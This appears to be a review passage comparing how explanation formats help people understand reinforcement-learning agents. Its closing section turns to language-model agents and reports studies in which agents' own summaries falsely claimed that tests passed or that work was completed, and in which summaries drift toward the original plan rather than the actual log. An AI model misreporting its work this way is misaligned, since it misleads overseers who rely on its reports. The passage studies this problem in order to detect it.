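### Saliency maps with selected clips

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency maps together with policy summaries. The researchers recruited 133 people online and trained three Pac-Man agents, one with the game's ordinary rewards, one with rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Every participant saw five short clips of each agent. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, chosen for importance and variety, and two saw clips chosen at random from recorded play, so common situations were more likely to appear. In each pair, one group also saw green saliency maps over the video.

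Participants first selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which of the two should play on their behalf. The researchers excluded 5 participants from the analysis of the first task and 11 from the second for not watching enough of the videos.

| Clips | Maps | Object score | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction with first task (out of 5) |
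|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The researchers measured effect sizes with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 if everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other. On the object task, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips had an effect of 0.34 without maps (p = 0.008) and 0.58 with them (p = 0.00003). On the comparison task, the clips had an effect of 0.30 without maps (p = 0.014) but only 0.13 with them (p = 0.18).

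Adding maps produced no significant improvement on any measure. With random clips, the share of correct choices rose from 54% to 65% (effect size 0.21, p = 0.062), but the object score halved. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved this score and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.04. They hadn't planned such a test, and one result of this size among so many comparisons could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that adding an unhelpful format does no harm.

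The written descriptions are the best sign that the formats complement each other. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average description score was 2.13 with saliency maps and 1.50 without, an effect of 0.20 (p = 0.088). People who saw maps more often wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, while people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips more often identified goals such as power pills. This difference fits the argument for combining the formats, but the evidence that combining them helps is weak.

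After the first task, people were significantly more satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with random ones, whether or not they saw saliency maps, with effects of 0.27 and 0.29. The maps made no significant difference to satisfaction. After the comparison task, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. Some people in pilot studies also misread the highlighting. They thought an agent with widely spread attention was good because it seemed to be considering more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned what was important. The 17 participants with AI training who completed the comparison task did better with maps than without, but each group had only four or five of them, so the result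 only justifies running a larger study.

### Reward bars with selected states

Reward bars should be easier to interpret than a highlighted region, because they name the rewards and show their direction. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested them in two studies, one using a motorway simulator (127 participants analysed) and the other Pac-Man (159). Participants saw states chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS or sampled at random from the agent's play, with or without bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, they said which the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

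The table gives the p-values for the main comparisons of overall accuracy.

| Comparison | Motorway | Pac-Man |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adding bars to random states | 0.014 | < 0.001 |
| Adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS states | 0.018 | < 0.001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random states, no bars | not significant | 0.002 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random states, with bars | not significant | not significant |

Bars helped in both environments. Bars with states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS worked better than HIGHLIGHTS alone, but not significantly better than bars with random states.

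People without bars watched short videos, while people with bars saw a single still image of each state, because the researchers expected the bars to take time to read. The groups with bars therefore didn't see the moments before and after each decision, which makes their higher scores more impressive. But the study can't show what people would have learned from bars and video together, or rule out that still images were easier to study than video.

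The test also favoured the bars, because a viewer who has to say which reward an agent prioritises can often just look for the tallest one. The researchers had worked out the correct answers for the Pac-Man agents partly from the Q-values, which the bars showed split by reward type. The researchers acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task so well that HIGHLIGHTS had little to add.

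The combination looked more promising when an agent's preferences were close together. The next table shows how often people answered correctly in two such cases. The motorway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the Pac-Man agent slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills.

| What people saw | Motorway: speed over lane changes | Pac-Man: ghosts over pills |
|---|---:|---:|
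| Random states | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states | 26% | 30% |
| Random states and bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states and bars | 55% | 31% |

In the motorway case, the combination had the highest score, but its 95% confidence interval (41% to 69%) overlaps heavily with that for bars and random states (34% to 54%). In the Pac-Man case, it did no better than HIGHLIGHTS alone. Guessing among three possible answers would give 33%, so none of the formats solved this problem. The researchers also appear to have picked out both cases after finding no overall advantage, so the cases are better for suggesting a new experiment than for settling the question.

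Satisfaction ratings barely reflected the bars' effect on accuracy. On the motorway, satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction was 4.93 out of 7 for random clips and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three groups. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars were about as satisfied as people who saw bars, although they were much less accurate.

### When a second format helps

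The driving study by Amitai and colleagues is still the clearest success for combining formats. Outcome videos and reward bars together did better than either alone. The two formats gave different information, and both were relevant to the question.

In the Pac-Man and motorway studies with bars, the second format could add less because the bars already showed people most of what they needed to identify an agent's priorities. A better selection of states could only reduce the remaining errors.

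The saliency maps in the study by Huber and colleagues contained new information, but it was poorly suited to the test, which was to identify the agents' goals. All three agents mostly attended to the area around Pac-Man, so the maps could do little to distinguish an agent that sought power pills from one that avoided ghosts.

Useful information also takes time to absorb. Huber and colleagues overlaid their maps on moving video, which participants found hard to follow even though they could pause it. Anderson and colleagues used still images but limited most decisions to eight minutes. Some participants who saw both formats complained that they couldn't find the main factor among all the maps and bars. More time might have solved this, but someone supervising a real delivery robot may have much less than eight minutes.

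Extra information helps people describe an agent's strategy more than it helps them predict its next move. When describing a strategy, people can list everything they have noticed, and in the strategy game each correct idea earned points. To predict a move, they have to decide which of those ideas matters at that moment.

At decision 6 in the strategy game, one participant with both formats reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health, an idea that earned points in the description task. But this time the agent attacked a different target. A participant with no explanation correctly predicted its choice by picking the enemy with the least health. The first participant predicted wrongly despite having a better general rule, so errors like this one don't necessarily mean that people were overwhelmed.

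Anderson and colleagues suggest giving people explanations on demand, and Huber and colleagues propose starting with a policy summary and showing saliency maps only on request. This would save time at easy decisions. For four of the 14 decisions in the strategy game, at least 75% of people with no explanation predicted correctly, so they had little need for maps or bars.

But people don't always know when they need an explanation. At decision 4, most participants expected the agent to attack an enemy tank threatening an allied city. The agent ignored tanks unless they were the only enemies left, and none of its six reward types was for destroying one. Only 19 people predicted its choice correctly, and 13 of them had seen reward bars at earlier decisions. Someone who thought the tank was the obvious target would have had no reason to ask for the bars.

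## Direct comparisons between formats

The factorial studies offer limited guidance to a designer who has room for only one explanation format, because they mainly tested whether a second format adds anything to a first. Several other experiments compared formats directly on the same task, but they differ in how closely they matched the formats' content.

### Four formats and four possible goals

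Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people online to identify the goals of their four Ms. Pac-Man agents. The goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life quickly. Each participant answered four questions with each of four formats, in random order.

One format was a video of what the agent had done after a similar moment in training. Another was a reward summary, which used text and a figure to show the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps. The remaining two covered only the next action. One was a sentence naming the action, and the other was a SARFA saliency map highlighting what had influenced it.

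| Format | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video of similar behaviour | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward summary | 34.9% | 9 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 5 |

The video was the only format that let people identify every goal clearly more often than by guessing. They were right most often about the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and least often about the agent that ate dots (40.5%). People who watched the dot-eating agent chose "energy pills and ghosts" slightly more often than the right answer. An agent that clears a maze of dots will also run over energy pills, so a short clip can fit both goals.

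Accuracy with the reward summary varied widely with the agent's goal. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tried to lose a life, but only about 30% of the time about the other three. The life-losing agent received −0.5 for every time step it stayed alive, so its summary showed negative rewards, and viewers could recognise it from the minus signs alone. The others received only positive rewards: one got 1 for each dot, another got 1 for each energy pill or ghost, and the third got 0.5 for each time step survived. To tell these three apart, viewers had to infer, for example, survival from a steady run of 0.5s, or pills and ghosts from an occasional 1.

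Many people seem to have missed even the minus signs. Someone who always noticed them, and guessed among the other three goals when there were none, would be right 50% of the time overall, which is nearly as good as the result for the video. The summaries therefore contained a good deal of information that people didn't use.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the image people considered important for each goal differed from those the network used. The maps also don't show whether the agent is seeking or avoiding what they highlight, so a highlighted ghost fits both an agent trying to survive and one trying to lose a life.

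### Confidence, ease and accuracy

Participants rated their confidence in every answer, how easy each format made the task, and how well it helped them understand the agent's goal. The next table compares these ratings with accuracy. An answer counts as confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident".

| Format | Confident answers | Confident answers that were correct | Ease (out of 5) | Understanding (out of 5) |
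|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward summary | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action sentence | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Across all four formats, people were confident in more than half of their answers, and about 62% of those confident answers were wrong.

The video came first on every measure, but for the other formats the ratings matched accuracy poorly. The reward summary had the second-highest accuracy and the lowest ratings for ease and understanding. People rated the next-action sentence almost as high as the video for understanding, although they were right about half as often with it. A sentence such as "The agent will move left" is very easy to understand, and people may have rated how well they understood the sentence rather than the goal.

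Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentence, the 48 "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time, compared with about 29% for the three levels below, but that difference could be due to chance.

People who spent longer on the whole survey were somewhat more accurate (r = 0.325). With the next-action sentence, correct answers took longer than wrong ones (p = 0.029), perhaps because people had to imagine how one move could serve each goal. The other three formats showed no such difference.

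### What the goal test leaves open

The study had no condition without explanations. This matters less than usual for accuracy, because each of the 20 game frames appeared with explanations of all four agents, so the frame gave no clue to the right answer. People who saw only the frames should therefore have averaged 25%. The missing condition would be more useful for interpreting confidence, because we don't know how sure people would have been if they had guessed from the frame alone.

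Each person also answered only four questions per format, so one lucky guess could raise their score by 25 percentage points. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Towers and colleagues would change all of this if they repeated the study. They also note that the agents sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals, which could mislead a careful viewer.

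The formats also differed in content. The video and the reward summary covered the future, while the sentence and the saliency map covered one action. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, so an explanation that covers many steps has an advantage. The two text formats came second and third and had different content, which is another reason not to treat the results as a ranking of video, text and images.

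A fairer test of video against text would use a written description of the clip, such as "The agent eats an energy pill and then chases two ghosts." If people did as well with this description as with the video, the video's advantage would come from showing what happens next.

### One policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, came much closer to isolating format. They took one policy for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and presented all of it in four ways:

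- a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no checks that ends in actions;
- basic text, which a template generated from the tree;
- modified text, with simpler wording and indentation;
- a program, written as "if" and "else" statements.

For example, one part of the delivery robot's policy is "If the short route has one mud cell and the detour is at most two steps longer, take the detour. Otherwise, take the short route." The same rule could be written as a decision tree with two checks or as a few lines of code. A person who followed any of these versions correctly would make the same predictions.

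The car's policy was a complete tree three levels deep, taken from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified. Because the tree was the policy itself, it described the car's behaviour faithfully, unlike a tree fitted to a neural network after training.

The analysis covered 231 people, each of whom saw one format. They first watched a one-minute video of the car, and then predicted what it would do next after each of four eight-second clips. They chose from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence. Then they received the explanation and answered the same four questions again. The main score combined accuracy with confidence:

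score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

For each question, δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone predicts wrongly with confidence 0.6, reads the explanation, and then predicts correctly with confidence 0.8. That question adds 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 to their score. Over four questions, the score can range from −8 to 8.

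People who saw the tree did best. In the statistical model, they got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with modified text (p < 0.001) and 1.1 more than people with basic text (p < 0.01). On the combined score, they scored 2.5 points higher than people with modified text, and people who saw the program scored 1.4 points higher than people with modified text (p < 0.05).

Since all four versions contained the same rules, this is the best evidence so far that format can affect how well people predict an agent. The tree likely helps because it reduces how much a person has to read. A tree with three levels of checks contains seven checks, but any one prediction requires only three. A person reading a paragraph has to find the relevant three first. In the egg-cooker experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, format made little difference, perhaps because the explanations covered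 only a handful of settings and there was less to search through.

The researchers had simplified the wording of the modified text, but the results show no sign that this improved predictions. The tree's estimated advantage was slightly larger over modified text than over basic text.

### What people preferred and what they could use

Participants in the motorway study rated modified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05), although they predicted less accurately with the text. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe this as a trade-off between preference and performance, but the other reported ratings don't favour text over the tree. Participants rated the tree and both kinds of text as easier to use than the program. The only reported difference in intention to use was between modified text and the program, and trust did not differ significantly between formats.

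As computer science experience increased, people did relatively worse with text than with the tree or program, and their preference for text over the program weakened. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, so this analysis depends on a small group. The tree's relative advantage was smaller for beginners, but the paper doesn't establish that they would predict better with text than with a tree. Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

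The introductory video showed the car either reaching a finish line or crashing. People who saw it crash had a worse attitude towards the explained agent but predicted its behaviour no less accurately. Ratings of an explanation may therefore partly reflect how well the agent performed just beforehand.

Every participant answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement after reading an explanation could come from practice. All four groups had the same practice, so the formats can still be compared. But no group repeated the questions without an explanation, so the study can't show whether the text helped, or by how much.

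### Scripted explanations of advice

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared a wider range of explanations but did not use a learned policy. Their 286 participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions that required common-sense inferences about imaginary people. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong five times. The researchers wrote all the suggestions and explanations, and each explanation supported the suggested answer even when that answer was wrong.

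One group saw no explanation. Each of the other groups saw one of seven kinds: a sentence naming the most relevant feature, a counterfactual sentence, a decision tree, feature importance scores, similar past cases, a table of probabilities, or a sentence giving the percentage of experts who chose each answer.

Accuracy, completion time, trust and willingness to follow the agent's advice did not differ significantly between the eight groups. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences. It also tested how people use advice rather than how well they can predict an agent. A participant who knew the answer could ignore both the advice and the explanation.

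The groups did differ in how they rated the explanations on a 30-item questionnaire. Counterfactuals had the highest average, at 177, and the probability table had the lowest, at 145. The expert percentages scored 166, significantly more than the table (p = 0.025), although both presented a percentage for each answer. Putting the numbers into a sentence may explain the difference, but the sentence also attributed them to experts, while the table attributed them to the agent, and people may have found experts more convincing.

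The ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with the number of right answers, so they explained about 2% of the variation in right answers. Even people who had seen no explanations gave an average rating of 158, higher than the rating for the probability table.

*The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) gave people a clearer reason to examine each explanation. Seventeen participants directed a self-driving car through a simulated city. At every junction, the car recommended a direction and justified it with a sentence, a decision tree or a saliency map. After the first practice task, 30% of the recommendations were faulty. The researchers had warned participants that a faulty recommendation would be justified by something irrelevant, such as the time of day or the radio station.

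People accepted faulty advice significantly less often when given sentences than when given saliency maps (p < 0.01). They also preferred sentences to maps, and maps to trees. The task suited sentences, because a phrase such as "because it's near noon" reveals the fault, whereas the time of day is much harder to highlight in a picture of a street. The explanations were scripted, so the study doesn't show whether sentences produced by a real system would reveal its faults as clearly.

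The low preference for trees is consistent with the ratings in the motorway study, but the tests required different skills. People predicting the car's behaviour on the motorway had to apply a set of rules to a new situation, and a tree let them do this one check at a time. People trying to catch a faulty direction in the city only had to spot an irrelevant reason. A format that helps with one task may therefore help little with the other.

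Group averages also hid large individual differences in the city study. More than a quarter of participants did best with a format other than sentences, and some did worst with the format they liked most. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the study had only 17 people and three formats, and even people with identical abilities would not all score best with the same format.

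If the differences are real, a system could choose a format for each user. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) tested this in a similar navigation task with written descriptions, decision trees and feature-importance maps. Participants identified faulty advice significantly better when the system balanced their preferences with their performance than when it considered only their preferences or did not adapt. But they gave more positive feedback to the system that considered only their preferences.

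### The same sentence, read or heard

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) kept the wording of explanations identical and changed only how people received them. Participants played Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent prepare food together in a small kitchen. The agent's learned policy had two levels. A "manager" chose one of 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a "worker" chose the individual moves to carry it out.

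A template turned the chosen subtask into a sentence, such as "I want to put onion in pot." The manager could change its choice at every time step, and pilot participants found a constant stream of sentences overwhelming. The final system therefore gave explanations only at certain moments, such as when the person blocked the agent's path, and at least six seconds apart. One group read each sentence on the screen for four seconds, another heard it through speech synthesis, and a third received no explanations.

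The analysis covered 38 people, who each played four 80-second sessions.

| Group | People | Average score | Improvement per session |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanations | 14 | 125.00 | 5.39 |
| Text | 14 | 112.86 | 8.00 |
| Speech | 10 | 116.00 | 11.20 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in workload, and the average ratings for mental demand were almost identical for text and speech. Fernandes and Sardinha designed the study to detect large effects and acknowledge that it was too small to detect the moderate ones they observed. The faster improvement with speech is therefore only a reason to run a larger study. It might also reflect a lower starting point, because the groups with explanations did not achieve higher scores.

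The text and speech explanations contained the same information, but several people in the text group reported not noticing the explanations until later sessions. In the full version of *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one participant describes noticing them only in the last session, which was also their best. People in the speech group reported no such problem. In a fast game, speech may be useful mainly because players don't have to look away from what they are doing.

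The content also had limited value. Each sentence described what the agent was about to do but not why, and experienced players may have been able to see what it was about to do for themselves. Most participants were experienced, with an average self-rated familiarity with games of 8.1 out of 10. The agent also sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, so its behaviour no longer matched the explanation, whichever format was used.

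### A named feature or a demonstration

The comparison in *Robots That Know What to Ask* concerned people who were teaching a robot instead of predicting it. A robot arm was learning to carry a mug while keeping it upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. Its initial demonstrations had left one of these four features unclear. Twelve people then moved the arm by hand to correct it, after receiving each of three kinds of guidance in turn:

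- no guidance beyond a request to show how to move the mug;
- a rollout, in which the robot performed the movement it currently thought best;
- a template sentence, "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]", followed by a request to focus on that feature.

The researchers added people's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, trained a new reward function and measured how much better or worse its chosen paths were. The average change was 0.021 with the template, −0.016 with the rollout and −0.018 without guidance. The template did significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), which did not differ from each other. The measure is normalised by the range of possible rewards, so even the template's improvement was small.

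However, the learning method also treated the template group's demonstrations differently. It gave the features different weights in the new and initial demonstrations, on the assumption that the new ones were mainly informative about the named feature and the initial ones about everything else. In the main analysis, the researchers did not apply this weighting to demonstrations that followed a rollout or no guidance, because they couldn't know which feature people had been thinking about.

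Without the weighting, the change with the template was −0.017, about the same as for the other two kinds of guidance. When the researchers weighted all three sets of demonstrations the same way, the template still had the highest average, but the differences were not significant (all p ≥ 0.183). Most of the measured benefit therefore depended on the weighting. The sentence justified using that weighting, which is a real advantage, but the study doesn't show that the sentence itself led people to give better demonstrations. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

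The sentence did change what people paid attention to. Most said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the problem. The two explanations differed in content as well as format, because the sentence stated the problem, which people had to work out for themselves from the rollout. A rollout with the laptop circled would have been a closer comparison.

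The named feature was also always correct in the experiment. Outside it, a robot would have to infer which feature was unclear and could name the wrong one. Since people seemed to pay less attention to features that were not named, this mistake could distract them from the unclear feature.

Even a correct name could be misunderstood. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved the mug as far away as they could. Similarly, if a delivery robot said "I am uncertain how to handle mud", its supervisor wouldn't know whether it was being too cautious or not cautious enough. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

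Participants' preferences did not match the reward results. Five preferred the template, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked the template said it showed them where to focus. Those who liked the rollout said it gave them a concrete path to correct, which a sentence naming a feature can't provide.

### The comparisons side by side

The last column of the table indicates how far each result can be attributed to format.

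| Study | Formats | Task | Main result | Same information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Video, reward summary, next-action sentence, saliency map | Identify an agent's goal | Video 53.0%, reward summary 34.9%, sentence 28.7%, map 22.5% | No. Only the video and reward summary covered the future |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Decision tree, basic text, modified text, program | Predict a car's next actions | More correct predictions with the tree than with either text | Yes. All four gave the whole policy |
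| Silva and colleagues | Seven kinds of explanation, or none | Answer questions with an agent's advice | No significant difference in accuracy | No |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | Sentence, decision tree, saliency map | Reject faulty directions | Less faulty advice accepted with sentences than with maps | Uncertain. Sentences could name the fault directly |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Text, speech, or no explanation | Play a cooking game with an agent | No significant difference in score | Yes, but some people didn't notice the text |
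| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Template sentence, rollout, or no guidance | Correct a robot's reward | Better reward with the template, but no significant difference under equal weighting | No. Only the template named the unclear feature |

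## Execution traces and summaries of language-model agents

The agents in the earlier experiments chose from a short list of moves, such as turning left or speeding up. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by writing requests to tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, and reading the results. It may take dozens of steps on one task. It usually has no Q-values that a designer could display, but it leaves a great deal of text.

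The text from a language-model agent's run comes in three kinds. An execution trace is the log of the run, with its messages, tool calls and results. Written reasoning is what the model writes about its plans before and between tool calls. A summary is an account of the run that the agent or another program writes afterwards. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) stress that the model composes its plans and summaries, while the software around it records the tool calls automatically.

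Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor asks a coding agent to raise the mud penalty from 3 to 4 and check that nothing has broken.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | "I'll find the setting, change it and run the tests." |
| Execution trace | Opened the settings file; changed mud from −3 to −4; searched the test files for "mud" |
| Summary | "The mud penalty is now 4 and all tests pass." |

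The main difficulty with explaining language-model agents is that a full trace is often too long to read, while a summary is quick to read but can omit the step that mattered. Suppose an agent never ran the tests, but a supervisor reading the summary would think they had passed. The supervisor could see that the tests were never run in a trace of three steps, but would easily miss it in a trace of 60.

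### How the four formats carry over

Each format has a rough counterpart for language-model agents.

| Format | Counterpart | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Token attribution, which scores how much each piece of text affected one output | "mud" and "−3" highlighted in the settings file |
| Numbers | Rubric scores, which mark a run against set criteria | Followed its plan: 0 out of 1 |
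| Text template | A narrative written from the trace | "The agent changed the penalty but ran no tests." |
| Example behaviour | Selected steps or runs | The edit, before and after |

Only the rubric score and the narrative reveal the problem here, because token attribution can highlight only text that exists and a selection of steps can include only steps the agent took.

Choosing the steps is also harder without Q-values to rank them by, but one alternative is to look for error messages. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. In one case, a user clicked on the red steps and found that the agent had finished its research but failed to turn it into a web page. Giving the agent permission to write files fixed the problem. Looking for errors works well for commands that fail, but the coding agent's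 search of the test files would not have produced an error.

### Attribution and trace rubrics

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that attribution is poorly suited to explaining long runs, because it shows which inputs influenced one output, whereas people want to know where the run went wrong. Suppose an airline agent misreads a date at step 3, copies the wrong date into its notes and cancels the wrong flight at step 30. Attribution for the cancellation might correctly highlight the date in the notes, but the reader would still have to trace that date back to step 3.

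Their experiments test this argument only indirectly, because they applied token attribution to two programs that classified job advertisements rather than to an agent. They measured how stable the ranking of important words was when the text changed slightly. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple word-based model and 0.61 for a neural network. A stable ranking is useful, but it can still misrepresent how the model reached its classification.

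GPT-5 read each agent trace, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and flagged violations of six rubric criteria. The next table covers 50 airline customer-service tasks.

| Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Acted out of line with the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Departed from its plan | 21% | 13% |
| Handled errors poorly | 68% | 68% |
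| Chose an unsuitable tool | 26% | 29% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Runs in which the agent lost track of the state succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, but difficult tasks could cause both the agent to lose track and the run to fail. The percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper reports 22 and 28. Using 19 and 31, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, without correcting for the six criteria examined.

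The results from 33 web tasks are weaker still, because only two runs succeeded. GPT-5 flagged an unsuitable tool in 15 of the failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues call these mistakes decisive, but even if the flags were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run had one.

To connect the two approaches, they trained a simple model to predict success on the airline tasks from the six flags, and applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Acting out of line with the goal ranked first (0.47), followed by losing track of the state and using tools incorrectly (both 0.42). Yet incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs. Like the saliency maps in the study by Mahmud and colleagues, the ranking discards plus and minus signs, so a reader could mistake incorrect tool use for a leading cause of failure. It also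 describes the whole set of runs, so it can't show which problem made a particular run fail.

A rubric flag refers to a particular run, so a developer can look for the steps that led to it. But GPT-5 supplied all the labels, and the study did not test whether they helped people find faults.

### From a trace to a narrative

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, try to keep a narrative tied to the evidence by building a structured report first:

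1. A program converts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that can be checked separately.
3. For each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled, judging by its next action, and which ones the trace supports. It must point to the relevant entries.
4. Fixed rules discard proposals without suitable entries behind them, then compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence.
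5. A language model writes the narrative from this report.

In the coding example, the requirements are a penalty of 4 and a successful test run. The agent finishes as though it had met both, but no tool result shows a successful test run. The report would label that requirement "ungrounded", and the narrative should mention this gap.

One weakness of the method is that it also accepts the agent's own notes as internal evidence. If the agent had written "all tests pass" halfway through, the label could become "self grounded", which the scheme lists among the cases where behaviour matches the evidence. A supervisor would need to know that this evidence was only the agent's own claim.

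Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from agents that answered questions using tools. They compared it with asking a language model to write the structured report in one step, and with asking it to explain the raw trace directly. All three approaches used the same model. Direct explanation failed on 99 traces, even with up to 20 attempts at each, while the full method had no failures. Some traces were too long for the model's input limit, as a trace and its instructions could exceed 250,000 tokens.

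People then rated narratives of 32 traces from 12 questions. The table shows the percentage of favourable ratings that people and a language-model judge each gave to the 86 narratives they both assessed.

| Source of the narrative | Faithful to the trace, people | Complete, people / model | Good overall, people / model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 100% | 94% / 94% | 97% / 91% |
| Report written in one go | 87% | 48% / 71% | 55% / 68% |
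| Raw trace | 48% | 70% / 100% | 22% / 83% |

The first two rows allow a good comparison of the reports' content, because the same model turned both kinds of report into narratives under the same instructions. People rated narratives from the full method as significantly more complete and better overall, but the difference in linguistic quality was not significant (p = 0.078). Narratives written directly from the raw trace often seemed complete but misdescribed the run.

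The model judge gave a poor overall rating to only 11 of the 33 narratives that people rated poorly. It did better at judging faithfulness when it could check narratives against the full method's structured report. It then caught 14 of the 16 that people considered unfaithful, but it also rejected about 20 that people had accepted.

Nobody had to use a narrative to find a fault, and the method doesn't attempt to establish whether the agent's final answer is correct.

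### What an agent's own summary leaves out

Most users see the summary the agent writes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined these summaries in 5,851 coding sessions from real developers, which contained 355,942 tool calls. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

That figure exaggerates the problem because the method matched each claim in a summary to at most one action. The typical session had 59 actions and four claims, so its summary could cover no more than 7% of the actions, even if one claim was "I edited all 12 files". The share of actions mentioned was only about 1.6 percentage points lower when a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse summary is a poor predictor of such changes.

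The claims with no support in the log are more worrying. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no action to support 63 of them. This proportion doesn't apply to summaries in general, because the sample excluded claims that a simple search for a file name or command had already settled. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, and another reported creating a request to merge code when it had only inspected existing work. A language model that checked the same 99 claims accepted 66 of them, compared with 36 by hand, so this judge also accepted too many.

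They also asked whether summaries drift towards the original plan. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the summary R to sequences of six action types, such as "read", "write" and "execute". LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

Repair is positive if the summary resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), so the further agents departed from the plan, the more their summaries tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. Some of this correlation comes from how the two measures are defined. When divergence is 0, the log contains the entire plan in order, so the summary can't resemble the plan more than it resembles the log, and repair can't be positive.

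The action types are also coarse. In the real case where the tests never ran, the analysis had classed command-line searches as "execute", the same type as running a test. If it classed the mud-penalty agent's searches the same way, both plan and log would be "read, write, execute", and divergence would be 0 even though the agent had skipped the one step that could justify its claim.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

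An execution trace can show whether an agent followed its stated plan, but not whether it acted for its stated reason. Suppose a coding agent writes, "I'll skip the tests because this change is small." The trace can confirm that it skipped them. To test the reason, a researcher could ask for a large change and see whether the agent runs the tests. If it skips them again, the size of the change probably wasn't the reason the first time.

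Chaduvula and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning can differ from what drove its behaviour, especially when tool results or stored notes strongly affect later decisions. They recommend linking each stated intention to the action and result that followed, which would show, for example, when an agent said it would run tests but did not.

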